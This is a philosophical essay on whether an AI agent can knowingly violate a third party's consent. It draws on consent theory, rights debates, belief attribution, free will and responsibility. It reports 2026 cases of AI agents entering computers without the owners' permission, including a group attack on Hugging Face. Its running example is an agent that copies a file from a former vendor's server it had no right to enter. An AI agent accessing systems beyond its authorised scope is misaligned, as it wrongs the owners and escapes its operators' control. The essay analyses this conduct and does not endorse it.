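# Can an AI System Knowingly Violate a Third Party's Consent? The Evidence of Knowledge and Choice

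## Consent, unauthorised crossing and knowing violation

Consent is a person's permission for something that would otherwise wrong them. A guest may walk into a house, and a technician may read a company's files, because someone entitled to give permission has done so. Without that permission the same act crosses a boundary, and what the person who crossed it knew matters both morally and legally. A walker who strays onto a farm in fog and one who reads the sign and climbs the fence have both entered without permission, but only the second has done so knowingly. In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their systems had entered computers without the owners' permission, which raised the practical question of whether an AI system can be aware that an owner has not agreed and choose to go ahead anyway.

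The systems in question are AI agents, each built around a language model, which is a program that continues text. A surrounding program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. When the model writes a call to a tool, the surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A run is one execution of this loop on one task, from the first prompt to the end. The transcript records the run's messages, tool calls and results and, where the developer keeps it, the chain of thought, which is text the model writes to itself before it acts. During a run, an agent learns about who owns a machine only through text of this kind. Its only other source of information is its training. Here "agent" means only a system that acts step by step through tools, whether or not it is also an agent in the moral sense.

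Suppose a small publisher asks an agent to find the final print file of a book. The publisher is the operator because it sets the task and its limits, which together make up the scope. The agent searches the publisher's folders without success, finds the address of another machine in old correspondence, connects to that machine and copies the file. The machine belongs to a printing firm that the publisher stopped using years ago. The firm is a third party because it did not build the agent, does not use it and did not set its task.

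Four descriptions of this entry are easy to confuse. The first is that the firm had not consented, which can be true even if nobody there had ever thought about the publisher's agent. The second is that the firm had refused, for example by writing to former customers that they could no longer fetch files. The third is that the firm agreed because someone deceived it, as when an employee let the agent in after a message presented it as the firm's own auditor. In that case the firm did agree, and the doubt is whether its agreement permits anything. The fourth, that the agent knew, is about the agent rather than the firm, and it can be true or false alongside any of the others. For example, an agent can enter without knowing that the owner has expressly refused, or it can know that it lacks permission from an owner who has never said anything.

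An unauthorised crossing is entry into what belongs to another person without that person's permission, whatever the entrant believed. A knowing violation is an unauthorised crossing in which the entrant knew that permission was missing and chose to go ahead.

### What consent does

The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd compared consent to magic in *The moral magic of consent* (1996). People create obligations for themselves by promising and rights for others by consenting, and in each case a few words, or less, change what somebody may do. The power to consent belongs to the person whose claim is at stake, so however broadly the publisher words the task, it cannot waive the printing firm's claim that outsiders keep out of the firm's machines. The instruction "Get the file wherever it is" widens the agent's scope but does not change that claim. Conversely, if the firm is glad to let the agent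 in but the publisher has told the agent to stay on the publisher's own network, entering breaks the publisher's rule but does not cross the firm's boundary.

Hurd (2024), in *The Normative Force of Consent*, distinguishes eight accounts of what consent does. On two of them, consent restricts the person who gives it, so the firm, having agreed, may not complain later, although what happened to it may still have been a serious wrong. On the other six, consent removes an obligation from the other party, so the firm has no grounds to complain that it was wronged. The idea of an unauthorised crossing fits these six better, because if consent only barred the owner from complaining afterwards, an entry with permission and an entry without it could be the same wrong. Even on these six accounts, consent may not be enough to make an act moral. The firm's consent waives only its own claim, not the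 claims of other customers whose manuscripts are on the same server.

Consent also covers some acts and not others. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, describes the standard framework as one in which consent waives a right, which leaves open which acts a given consent permits. Permission to fetch one print file does not include permission to read the payroll. *Consent in the Law* (2007) adds that for consent to be adequate, the person must have the relevant capacity, be informed, choose without being forced, and signal the choice clearly.

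Deception affects the information on which a person consents. In *The Ontology of Consent*, Alexander (2014) admits that how much a person must know for their consent to count is a difficult question on which there is too little theory. A lie about who is entering, and on whose behalf, seems to invalidate the firm's consent, but a message promising that the agent would finish by noon, when it took until three, hardly seems to. The agent's own position depends on whether it wrote the lie itself or received a yes that someone else's lie had produced. In the second case, it has a sign of permission and no reason to doubt it.

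Acting without consent is also not always wrong. *Consent in the Law* calls inferring a wrong from missing consent the Fallacy of Necessity, and a distinction in McMahan (2005), *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, helps explain why the inference fails. Someone who acts against a right with moral justification infringes it, while someone who does so without justification violates it. An agent that entered the printing firm's server to stop a machine from catching fire might only infringe the firm's right, but looking for a mislaid file would not justify entering.

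### A state of mind, a communication, or both

Philosophers disagree about what consent requires. Alexander holds that it is the mental state of waiving one's objection to the act. In this view, words, nods and signatures are evidence of consent but not part of it, though their presence or absence can affect how culpable someone is for acting. Tom Dougherty, by contrast, has argued that valid consent always requires public behaviour, and that this behaviour must be communication when the stakes are high. A third group requires both the mental act and behaviour that signifies it. *Permissive consent*, which surveys the debate, calls this the hybrid view.

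The camps are not as distinct as their labels suggest. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, read Dougherty as requiring both an attitude and its communication, which would make him a hybrid theorist. By their account, he argues that consent is like a promise, which is not made unless it reaches the promisee. They accept this about promises but not about consent. *Permissive consent* argues that the usual objections to consent "in the mind alone" can be answered, but that real consent changes other people's reasons for acting in a distinctive, robust way, and that this is a much deeper problem for any purely mental account.

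The accounts disagree when the owner's state of mind does not match what the owner signals. The communication column below uses the pure version of that view, in which consent requires no attitude.

| | State of mind | Communication | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner inwardly agrees but gives no sign | Permission exists | Permission is missing | Permission is missing |
| The owner gives a sign of agreement without inwardly agreeing | Permission is missing | Permission exists | Permission is missing |
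| The owner neither agrees nor gives a sign | Permission is missing | Permission is missing | Permission is missing |
| To know that permission is missing, an entrant must know | that the owner did not inwardly agree | that no sign of agreement covered the entry | that at least one of the two was absent |

The bottom row matters most for an AI agent. On the mental account, the agent would need a well-founded belief about what was in the owner's mind, which it could only infer from signs. People face the same limit with one another. The inference is harder when the owner is a company, because a company has no single mind. The technician who left a folder open may not have cared who looked, while the director might be appalled.

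If consent is a communication, whether it was given depends on messages, notices and settings, which a transcript can contain. An agent that has read a letter of refusal has read the refusal itself, and doesn't need to infer what the director privately felt. Silence is harder to interpret, because permission may exist somewhere the agent didn't look. The hybrid view makes it easiest to know that permission is missing, since the absence of either half is enough, and hardest to be sure that permission exists, since both halves must be present.

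Suppose a director has decided that former customers are welcome to the files but has told nobody. On Alexander's view, the publisher's agent crosses no boundary when it enters, although a human who entered without evidence of consent could still be blamed. If consent must be communicated, the agent does cross a boundary. Alexander, Hurd and Westen have argued that Dougherty's version of the communication view misjudges people's culpability when what someone has decided and what they have communicated don't match. Dougherty replies that his version has no such implication. With most strangers' servers, permission is missing on either view, because the owner neither thought of the agent nor signalled anything to it. The dispute still affects what the agent would have had to be aware of to violate consent knowingly.

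### How owners signal permission on a computer

On a computer, the signs of what an owner wants are mostly settings, with some accompanying text. Some of these signs are much clearer than others.

Publishing a page on the open web gives anyone permission to read it, but not to alter it or access whatever else is on the same machine. A password restricts permission to the people the owner gave it to. If the printing firm issued a login to the publisher, then the publisher, and presumably anyone who works for it, may use that login for its intended purpose. A stranger who obtains the same login can get in but has no permission to do so, because the machine checks only that the password matches, not that the person typing it is entitled to use it.

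Some owners release data only on request, after the applicant registers, pays or makes a promise about how they will use it. Someone who gets the data without meeting those conditions does not have permission. Written terms can also forbid access that the site technically allows. For example, a page may load for an automated visitor even though the terms linked at its foot exclude automated visitors. The owner has refused access, but an agent that never opened the terms may not know this.

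A revoked credential comes closest to a refusal addressed to one particular entrant, because the owner had given permission and then withdrew it. But the entrant may see only a notice that the login failed, which looks the same as the notice for a mistyped password.

Getting past a barrier does not mean that the owner consented, and being blocked does not always mean that the owner refused, since servers also turn visitors away when they are overloaded or broken. Showing that an agent knew it lacked consent therefore requires asking what the particular sign meant and whether the agent had enough information to tell. On Alexander's mental account of consent, an issued password is good evidence that the owner agreed; on a communication view, issuing it can itself be the act of consent. The two accountsTreat a folder left open by mistake differently. On the mental account it permits nothing,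 because nobody agreed. On the communication view it depends on whether a setting that nobody meant to choose communicates anything, and the theory gives little guidance on that question.

### Can something violate a right without agency?

Suppose the agent in the printing firm's server has no more of a mind than a thermostat. Has it still violated the firm's right? For decades, moral philosophers have debated a similar question about killing in self-defence.

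In *Self-Defense*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1991) describes three situations. In the first, a driver who hates you tries to run you down. In the second, the driver is faultless because a villain has injected him with a drug that made him temporarily insane. In the third, a villain pushes a man off a cliff, and the man will crush you when he lands. Thomson holds that in all three you may kill the driver or the falling man to save yourself, because he will otherwise violate your right not to be killed.

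Thomson's argument about the drugged driver uses the terms of the jurist Wesley Hohfeld, in which a "privilege" is the freedom to do a thing and a "claim" is a right that another person not do it. The driver has no privilege of killing you, which is the same as your having a claim that he not kill you. He therefore infringes your claim if he runs you down, even though he was drugged. His innocence fully excuses him but does not give him permission, so a violation does not require fault. Thomson then extends this result to the falling man, who does nothing at all, and says that a violation does not require agency either. She argues this second step much more briefly, relying mainly on Frances Kamm's observation that if the man could steer as he fell, he would have to make a greater sacrifice to avoid hitting you than a bystander would have to make to stop him. That would be easy to explain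 if landing on you would violate your right.

Michael Otsuka (1994), in *Killing the innocent in self-defense*, was among the first of several critics to object that a falling stone has no right to kill you either. If lacking that right were enough, the stone would have a duty not to fall on you and would violate your rights by landing, which is absurd. A man thrown through the air by the wind or a villain has no more control over his fall than the stone does. Lang (2017), in *What Follows from Defensive Non-Liability?*, calls this the Stone Objection. McMahan explains that your having a right means that others are under a moral constraint, and nothing can constrain a boulder or a charging tiger in that way. He adds that a person is subject to such constraint only when exercising responsible agency.

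Otsuka's second argument, which he restates in *The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing* (2013), does not rely on the stone. In it, you can stop a runaway trolley only by throwing a grenade. If you may not throw it when an innocent person lies beside the track, you may not throw it when the same person is trapped inside the trolley, since a change of place should make no moral difference. But then it is hard to see why you may kill him when the danger is his own falling body. The falling man therefore has the same moral standing as a bystander and, like a bystander, violates nothing.

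Thomson could reply by restricting her view to moral agents, a move that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) attributes to Kamm. The view would then apply to the falling man, who is a moral agent, but not to the stone. People do fail in duties without exercising agency, as when someone forgets a lunch they had promised to attend. Lang finds a reply along these lines not obviously unsatisfactory, but expects it to end in stalemate.

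The account of violating a right carries over to computers, but the permission to kill does not, and the positions have quite different implications for an AI agent. If Thomson is right without restriction, the agent violates the firm's right simply by being in the server without permission, and so does a backup script with a wrong address in it. "Violation" then implies almost nothing about the intruder, so anything "knowing violation" implies about it must come from the word "knowing". If the account covers only moral agents, the question becomes whether an AI agent is one. The falling man qualifies because he is a moral agent in ordinary life, even though he was pushed. An AI agent has no such settled standing, so the restriction that helps Thomson with people leaves the machine's case open.

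On the view Otsuka and McMahan share, an agent's entry violates a right only if it is an exercise of responsible agency. Otsuka counts agents as responsible if they are of sound mind, in control of the action and aware of its likely consequences. If an AI system cannot meet some such test, it no more violates the firm's rights by entering than a storm does by causing damage, and any wrong lies with the people who built the system or set it to work. The firm may still throw the system out, just as no one in the debate denies that you may destroy the stone.

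*Enforcement Rights Against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion* defines an intrusion as any case in which someone fails to meet the conditions a right sets and lacks the holder's permission. An intrusion that does not come from a sufficiently autonomous choice, such as an infant's, is neither permissible nor impermissible. An unauthorised crossing by a mindless agent would be similar. Even where there is agency, a wrong may not require fault. Slavny (2025) argues in *Relational Fault and Unforeseeable Victims* that one person can wrong another without being at fault in relation to them.

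The Stone Objection seems to defeat Thomson's unrestricted version. But on all these views, a knowing violation requires knowledge and choice. For Otsuka and McMahan, they are part of what makes the entry a violation at all, and for Thomson, they are what makes a violation a knowing one. We can therefore address the question about AI systems without deciding the case of the falling man.

### The five elements

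For an AI agent to have knowingly violated a third party's consent, five things have to be true of the same entry.

1. A real third party existed, and the agent believed so. The two halves can come apart. Thomson describes a man, Alfred, who gives his dying wife what he takes to be poison and is in fact the only cure; he is gravely at fault, and yet he does nothing impermissible. An agent that breaks into a mock company in a test, taking it for a real one, is in Alfred's position: there is no owner to wrong. In the opposite case the agent takes a real company for part of a simulation, a mistake of fact. Otsuka's example of such a mistake is a dignitary who draws a pistol to shoot a guest, in what she takes to be self-defence, because someone has projected the image of a pistol onto his hand. He holds her responsible though blameless. The agent's mistake goes deeper than hers, since she at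 least knows that a real person stands in front of her.

2. Consent was missing. The owner had never given it, had withdrawn it, had given it for something else, or had given it under a deception serious enough to void it. The operator's instructions do not settle this, whichever way they point.

3. The agent was aware that consent was missing. It is not enough that the agent should have realised, or that the information lay somewhere in the transcript. Strong suspicion falls short as well, though the law has separate grades of fault for those who take the risk or avoid finding out.

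4. The agent could have done otherwise. The falling man could not. What this requires of a machine depends on the theory of choice; on one account it is the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when they change.

5. The awareness bore on what the agent did. It need not have been a motive. A burglar who cares nothing for the owner's wishes still acts in the light of them, which is why he comes at night. But a model might write that a server belongs to someone else and then take its next step through a process in which that sentence played no part. The awareness and the entry would then stand side by side in the transcript, and the agent would not have gone ahead in the face of what it knew.

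## Whether an AI system can know and choose

Philosophers commonly take knowledge to be at least a true belief held on good grounds. If the publisher's agent opened the printing firm's letter of refusal during its run, a belief that permission was missing would be true, and the letter would be good grounds for it. The remaining question is whether the agent can have beliefs.

### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

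The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for belief that ignores what a system is made of. An observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts its behaviour from that. If the predictions succeed over a wide range of cases, the system has those beliefs. Dennett called this method the intentional stance, and philosophers call the general view interpretationism. The view is attractive because people already work out what others believe in this way, without examining their brains.

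List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, attributes choice-making agency to a system only where doing so explains the system better than a description without agency would, which excludes thermostats and chess computers. Without this requirement, a thermostat could pass the test, because one can say that it "believes" the room is cold and "wants" it warmer. List also treats successful prediction as evidence of agency, not as agency itself, much as a driving licence is evidence that somebody can drive.

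Dispositional accounts of belief are closely related. On Robert Stalnaker's version, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it were true. An agent that wants the print file and believes it is on the old machine will tend to look there. On Eric Schwitzgebel's version, a believer fits a whole profile that covers more than action, including feeling surprised when the file turns out to be missing. Someone who fits only part of the profile is somewhere between believing and not believing. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that almost all the theories it considers allow language agents to have beliefs and desires, but a system that feels nothing could fit only part of Schwitzgebel's profile.

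Smolin and Wilder (2026) based an experiment on the interpretationist idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: whether a patient needs a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the hidden werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case, they asked the same model sixteen separate questions. Three asked about likelihood, and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or take a bet at stated odds.

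They then assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all sixteen answers, and interpreted it as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision their formula was

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A higher z can only make "yes" more likely. The researchers fitted α and β separately for each question, and the model is as likely to answer yes as no where logit(z) = −α/β, which marks its threshold for acting. The simplicity of the formula is important. With a flexible enough formula, one number could encode any behaviour at all, and a good fit would mean nothing.

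In the most capable models, the number inferred from some answers predicted the others well. The predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. Among the models whose thresholds were plotted, the most capable also acted at close to the threshold it was given, whether the prompt expressed it as a probability, as penalties for two kinds of error or as betting odds. Weaker models' behaviour changed with the wording.

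This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for predicting how capable models behave. Smolin and Wilder admit that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. They also tested only one-off decisions, none involving permission, whereas an agent's run can have hundreds of steps. Still, their method suggests how to support the claim that the publisher's agent believed it had no permission. The belief would have to show up in more than one sentence of its reasoning. It should also affect how likely the agent thinks the firm is to object, whether it would advise a colleague to log in, and whether it drafts a request for access when it can.

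Ned Block devised a counterexample to all accounts that attribute beliefs on the basis of behaviour alone. He imagined a machine that stores a canned reply to every possible conversation. It would pass any behavioural test but, most people feel, understand nothing. Representationalists conclude that a belief needs an inner state that carries the content and affects what the system does. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) illustrates the difference with a user who mentions a personal detail that the model uses later in the conversation. An interpretationist may be satisfied with that, while a representationalist would also look for the detail inside the model's processing. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* therefore examines both internal representations and dispositions to act. Block's machine does little to undermine the claim that language models have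 beliefs, because they handle sentences that no one has written before and so cannot be working from a list. It is still a good reason not to infer too much from a single transcript.

David Chalmers sets the dispute aside in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, arguing that these systems can be understood as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers defines quasi-belief exactly as interpretationists define belief, but only as a stipulation and not as a theory of what belief is. The prefix makes no difference to an investigator who wants to know which warning an agent acted on, but it may considerably weaken the case for condemning the agent.

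Belief also differs from the awareness that a knowing violation requires. A sleeping woman still believes that the house next door is not hers. A language model may likewise have a belief from its training that strangers' servers are off limits, without using that belief when it processes a particular step.

### The role-play objection

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argued that a chatbot is best understood as playing a part. If the text a model has to continue opens as a dialogue with a helpful assistant, the likely continuation is what such an assistant would reply. They described this as "role-play all the way down", meaning that the beliefs belong to the character, as Hamlet's belong to Hamlet, and the model underneath has none of its own.

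Shanahan and colleagues' best argument comes from the game of 20 questions. A chatbot agrees to think of an object, answers a series of yes-or-no questions, and finally names, say, a teapot. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a kettle, which fits the earlier answers equally well. A person who had thought of a teapot would name it every time. The chatbot seems never to have settled on an object, and Shanahan and colleagues hold that it never settles on a single character either.

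The objection is serious when applied to the case of the printing firm's server. A sentence such as "we are not supposed to be in here" may appear in an agent's reasoning because stories about break-ins contain sentences like it. Shanahan and colleagues make the same point about science fiction, in which machines turn on people to protect themselves so often that a suitable prompt will lead a model to play that role. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* goes further and argues that language models cannot plausibly have the intentions that would give their words meaning, though people can still acquire knowledge from those words. If that is right, the sentence in the transcript is not an admission, but it could still help an investigator work out what happened.

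The argument from 20 questions depends on the chatbot having nowhere to record its choice. Shanahan and colleagues concede in a footnote that the chatbot could easily overcome this by writing the object down in a hidden internal monologue. Agents with a chain of thought have such a monologue. To measure how much difference it makes, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case, then took several separate probability estimates from each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates depended on which piece of reasoning they came from. So the text a model has already written commits it to some extent, but leaves much undecided.

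Training has also changed since 2023. Shanahan and colleagues focused on models that had only been trained to predict text. Beckmann and Butlin say that further training and the developer's instructions now shape one character, the helpful assistant, which the model plays by default. They cite experiments in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, gave it a broadly "evil" character even in unrelated conversations. A character that stable can have predictable habits, and interpretationists require only predictability.

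Suppose the model is only role-playing. If an actor playing a thief walks off with a real watch, he has taken a watch, and we can ask what he knew because he has beliefs apart from the character's. On the role-play view, the model has no such separate beliefs, so only the character's beliefs can explain the tool calls, which affect real machines. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that once a system can send email or use the web, the distinction between pretending to act for oneself and really doing so "starts to look a little moot". The role-play objection is therefore compatible with there being a knower, but it is a good reason to distrust any single sentence the model writes as evidence of what that knower knew.

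### The sentience objection

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that a system that cannot feel cannot be a moral agent. Her thought experiment concerns a moral zombie, which behaves just as people do but experiences nothing. If the zombie steps off someone's foot when she complains that it hurts, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason she gives, because something that has never felt pain does not understand what is wrong with causing it. Similarly, when a robot offers to carry heavy shopping, the shopper's aching arms are an instruction to it rather than a reason, because nothing matters to the robot. Véliz's view follows David Hume, who held that belief without feeling does not move anyone to act morally.

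Part of Véliz's argument is about the algorithms of its time. She writes that we can only programme an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons, which was true of software that sorted job applications. A language model may change course because of a sentence in its prompt, and the capable models that Smolin and Wilder tested changed their decisions when the stated costs of error changed. But better performance can't refute Véliz, because she allows that her zombie could perform perfectly. It would change course too, and she still denies that it acts for moral reasons.

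A better reply is that to know the printing firm has refused consent, an agent needs to understand ownership, permission and withdrawal, and it is hard to see why that would require experience of pain. Stepping on someone's foot is wrong mostly because it hurts, but entering the firm's server can be wrong without causing any pain, and the firm, being a company, cannot feel any. Véliz offers psychopaths as evidence that intelligence can come without moral understanding, since they can discuss moral arguments but feel no guilt. Yet a psychopath who breaks into a house generally knows that it is not his. If her account of him is right, he lacks an appreciation of why that matters, not the knowledge itself.

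Corporations raise another problem for the sentience requirement. A company feels nothing beyond what its staff feel, yet people hold companies responsible. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List takes this as a model for machines. Véliz could reply that a company gets its moral understanding from the people in it, who can feel, and that an AI system has no such people inside. List considers a similar worry and answers that what matters is whether the organisation as a whole can respond to reasons, however it does so. This disagreement is substantive, and no fact about how agents behave would settle it.

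Véliz's argument depends on the factual premise that algorithms feel nothing. She does not claim to prove this, and says she cannot prove it of rocks either, but she puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks otherwise. If someone proved that a particular system does feel, her argument would no longer count against that system.

### What choosing requires

If someone pushes a woman through a door, she has not chosen to enter. One natural explanation is that she couldn't have done anything else, and many philosophers have held more generally that a person is morally responsible for an act only if she could have done something else.

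Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) argues against the condition that a person is responsible for an act only if he could have avoided it. In his example, a man named Black wants Jones to do a certain thing. Black can control what Jones decides, but he prefers not to intervene unless he has to. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would make him do it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided doing it, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black had never existed.

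The publisher's agent could be in the same position as Jones in Frankfurt's example, with the surrounding program in the role of Black. The program would rewrite any step in which the model began to turn back, but the model never does. Critics of Frankfurt point out that Jones kept one small alternative, since he could at least have started to decide the other way. List also wants to keep the condition that a person acts freely only if they could have done otherwise. Dennett had cited Martin Luther, who reportedly declared that he could do no other, as a man who acted freely without an alternative. List replies that Luther did have an alternative, but could not have taken it without abandoning his values.

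John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza build a theory of control on Frankfurt's example. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they set Black aside, consider the process that actually produced the act, and ask what it would have done if the reasons had been different. The process must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, including some moral reasons. There must also be at least one possible situation in which the same process would meet a sufficient reason to do otherwise and would do otherwise because of it. The second requirement is deliberately much weaker than the first, because a weak-willed man who sees perfectly well that he should stop, but hardly ever does, is still responsible.

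Two agents might both read "private" on a login page and enter anyway. One would have turned back if the page had included a warning that the machine ran a hospital's ventilators, while the other would have continued regardless of what was on the page. Only the first has the control that Fischer and Ravizza describe, although the two transcripts may look identical. This kind of control is a better way to understand the requirement that the agent could have done otherwise, because it handles Frankfurt's case and an investigator can test for it.

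Language models also have alternatives in a much weaker sense. The surrounding program often picks each next word partly at random, using the probabilities the model assigns, so a run restarted from the same point may turn back one time and go in the next. This shows that both outcomes were possible, but not that the model chose between them, since a roulette wheel also has many possible outcomes and makes no choice.

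List thinks that even a fully deterministic machine can have real alternatives. The complete state of its hardware allows only one future, but many different hardware states could produce the same beliefs and desires, so more than one future may be possible for an agent with those beliefs and desires. He holds that this kind of possibility is what matters for choice. A sceptic may suspect that the other futures seem possible only because List's description leaves out the details of the hardware. Fischer and Ravizza's account does not depend on whether List is right, because they hold that their kind of control is compatible with determinism.

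List adds a third condition to agency and alternatives, which is that the agent's own mental states must make the difference to what it does. He requires that the agent would not have acted without the intention, and that with it the agent would also have acted in similar circumstances. This test works for the aim of getting the file, but it gives the wrong result for the awareness that permission is missing. A burglar who comes at night might have gone in even without knowing that the house was someone else's, but he is still a knowing burglar. His knowledge shows in his timing, or in the fact that a weightier reason of the same kind would have stopped him. So the evidence to look for in an AI agent is any change in its conduct in response to signs of refusal, even if those signs did not change its decision to enter.

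### "It only did what training made it do"

Véliz objects that people feel no moral outrage against algorithms because, given their design and input, the algorithms could not have acted otherwise. In this form, the objection proves too much, because it also seems to excuse a human burglar, who did not choose his genes or his upbringing. List remarks that a judge never requires a defendant to have controlled the whole process that formed his character. He cites a survey in which almost 60 per cent of philosophers held that free will is compatible with determinism, and quotes Dennett's observation that a person consists of about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism.

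A better version of the argument that training excuses an AI system depends on who did the shaping. Parents influence a child, but developers adjust billions of a model's parameters until it gives the answers they want. Derk Pereboom imagines a similar case, in which neuroscientists engineer a man's reasoning so that he decides to commit a murder. The man seems not to be responsible, even though he satisfies every ordinary test of control. Pereboom then describes cases progressively closer to normal life, finds no difference between them that would make the man responsible, and concludes that nobody is responsible in the sense that deserved blame requires. That conclusion applies to humans too, so anyone who wants to excuse only machines still has to find a relevant difference between training and upbringing.

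Fischer and Ravizza hold that an agent is responsible for an act only if the process behind it is the agent's own. This requires the agent to have come, on the basis of suitable evidence, to see itself as the source of what it does and as a fair target of praise and blame. A developer can train a model to describe itself this way, but a description produced by training is poor evidence of ownership. Children also learn to think of themselves as responsible because adults treat them that way, so AI systems are not entirely different in this respect. Even so, ownership looks like the weakest point in the case for holding an AI system responsible.

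Training could excuse an agent in a narrower, testable way. It may have rewarded finished tasks so heavily that no reason in the text the agent was reading could have stopped it. Such an agent would fail the test of reasons-responsiveness because of what it could do at the moment of entry, not because somebody had trained it. It could still know what it was doing, just as the man whom neuroscientists engineered to kill knows that he is killing someone.

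### Knowing, being responsible and deserving blame

"Knowingly" describes an agent's state at the time of an act. Moral responsibility concerns the agent's standing with others, to whom it owes an answer for what it did. The agent deserves blame only if that answer contains neither an excuse nor a justification.

Knowing that an act is not permitted is different from being responsible or deserving blame for it. A four-year-old who takes her sister's coin after being told not to may well know that she is not allowed to, but she is not responsible in the way an adult would be. A bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint knows that the robber has no right to the money, but she can explain why she did it, and the explanation clears her of blame. A driver who never looked at the crossing is responsible for the accident even though he did not know that anyone was there. So a finding that an AI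 agent knew it lacked permission would not settle whether it was responsible or deserved blame.

List requires three things of an agent before others may hold it responsible. It must be able to make moral judgements about its own choices and respond to them, have the information it needs for those judgements or reasonable access to it, and control which option it takes. Animals fail the first requirement even when they pursue goals cleverly. List saw no reason in principle why a machine could not meet all three, but he did not claim that any yet did. He also distinguishes free will from responsibility, treating free will as necessary for responsibility but not sufficient.

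In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders draw a different distinction, between moral accountability and responsibility. As Véliz quotes them, an agent is accountable for something good or evil if it is the source of it, but responsibility also requires the right intentional states. An artificial agent can therefore be accountable without having a mind, and Floridi and Sanders suggest that people can respond to a harmful one by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Véliz objects that accountability and responsibility belong together, since identifying a moral agent already means identifying someone we can evaluate as responsible.

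Their distinction is useful for describing an intrusion, whatever one thinks of the term. People can use it to trace the entry to the publisher's agent and take the agent out of service before anyone has settled what the agent knew. Because it doesn't depend on what the agent knew, it doesn't help show that a violation was knowing. An agent that mistook the firm's machine for the publisher's own would be just as accountable, in this sense, as one that had read the letter of refusal.

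Véliz's more practical worry is that talk of responsible machines will let the people who build and deploy them escape responsibility, but it need not. List compares developers with the parents of an adult, who helped to make him what he is but do not themselves act when he does. But developers, owners and operators are still responsible for their own actions, such as designing the system, authorising its use and running it. List proposes that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself is fit to be held responsible or a legal representative takes on the responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* replies that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking an AI system's quality.

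### Who the knower would be

If something knew that the firm had refused, it could be the model, a single run, or several runs together. The model is the set of numbers that training produced, often called the weights, and thousands of runs may use the same weights at once. Beckmann and Butlin report three reasons Chalmers gives against treating the model as the one we talk to: the model is an abstract object, it does not change during a conversation, and its behaviour differs so much between contexts that no single set of beliefs fits it.

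The hardware is no better a candidate, because a company may process successive steps of a conversation in New York, Texas and California, on machines that are each handling many other conversations at the same time. Beckmann and Butlin therefore favour the "virtual instance", meaning the model as it takes part in one conversation, wherever the computing happens. For an AI agent, this is roughly the run. Chalmers prefers the thread, a sequence of such instances that carry on the same conversation in turn, because a service may switch models halfway through.

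The run also suits the knowledge at issue here. A model learns in training what a password is for, and all its runs share that knowledge, but only the run that opened this particular firm's letter of refusal can know that the firm wrote it. Similarly, Smolin and Wilder found that a model's answers after one piece of reasoning helped to predict its answers after another, although answers that followed the same piece of reasoning generally predicted one another better. Asking the same model afresh a week later whether it knew is therefore a poor way to find out, because the new run never read the letter and can only guess what another run would have made of it.

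Jonathan Birch doubts that there is any lasting subject even within one conversation. A model works in separate passes, each producing one small piece of text, and according to Beckmann and Butlin, he thinks only the transcript and the shared weights connect one pass with the next. He calls the apparent conversational partner a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Beckmann and Butlin reply that the passes share much more, because the model stores intermediate results as it processes each word, and later passes use them directly. In Llama 3 70B, which is small by current standards, the pass after the first hundred words or word fragments draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 of these connections to earlier passes, each carrying 128 numbers.

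Birch's doubt may matter less for knowledge of a refusal than for the welfare of AI systems. The pass that issues the command to enter needs access to the letter at that moment, and the text alone can provide it, as a diary does for someone with a bad memory. If the surrounding program had cut the letter to make room for newer text, the run might no longer know at its four-hundredth step what it knew at its twelfth. The doubt is a bigger problem for those who require sentience. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Birch thinks the only plausible candidates for consciousness are single passes and the physical machines, and a subject that lasts for one pass would cease to exist before it could finish writing the command.

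A change of character during a run complicates the question further. Beckmann and Butlin treat two other views as serious rivals to their own. On the first, the subject is a character within one conversation, and on the second, it is a character that the model plays across many conversations. If the agent read the letter as a careful assistant and later text drew it into the role of a daring intruder, the first view implies that one subject read the letter and another entered the server. That seems too convenient an excuse, since people who act out of character still know what they knew before.

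Knowledge and choice are harder to assess when several runs act as a group, as some agents did in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued that some organised groups, such as companies and courts, are agents in their own right. List's reason is that economists and political scientists can't make sense of what firms and states do without treating them as having aims and beliefs. Cooperation alone doesn't make a group an agent. Villagers who look after a well together are still separate agents, and pedestrians on a street are even less organised.

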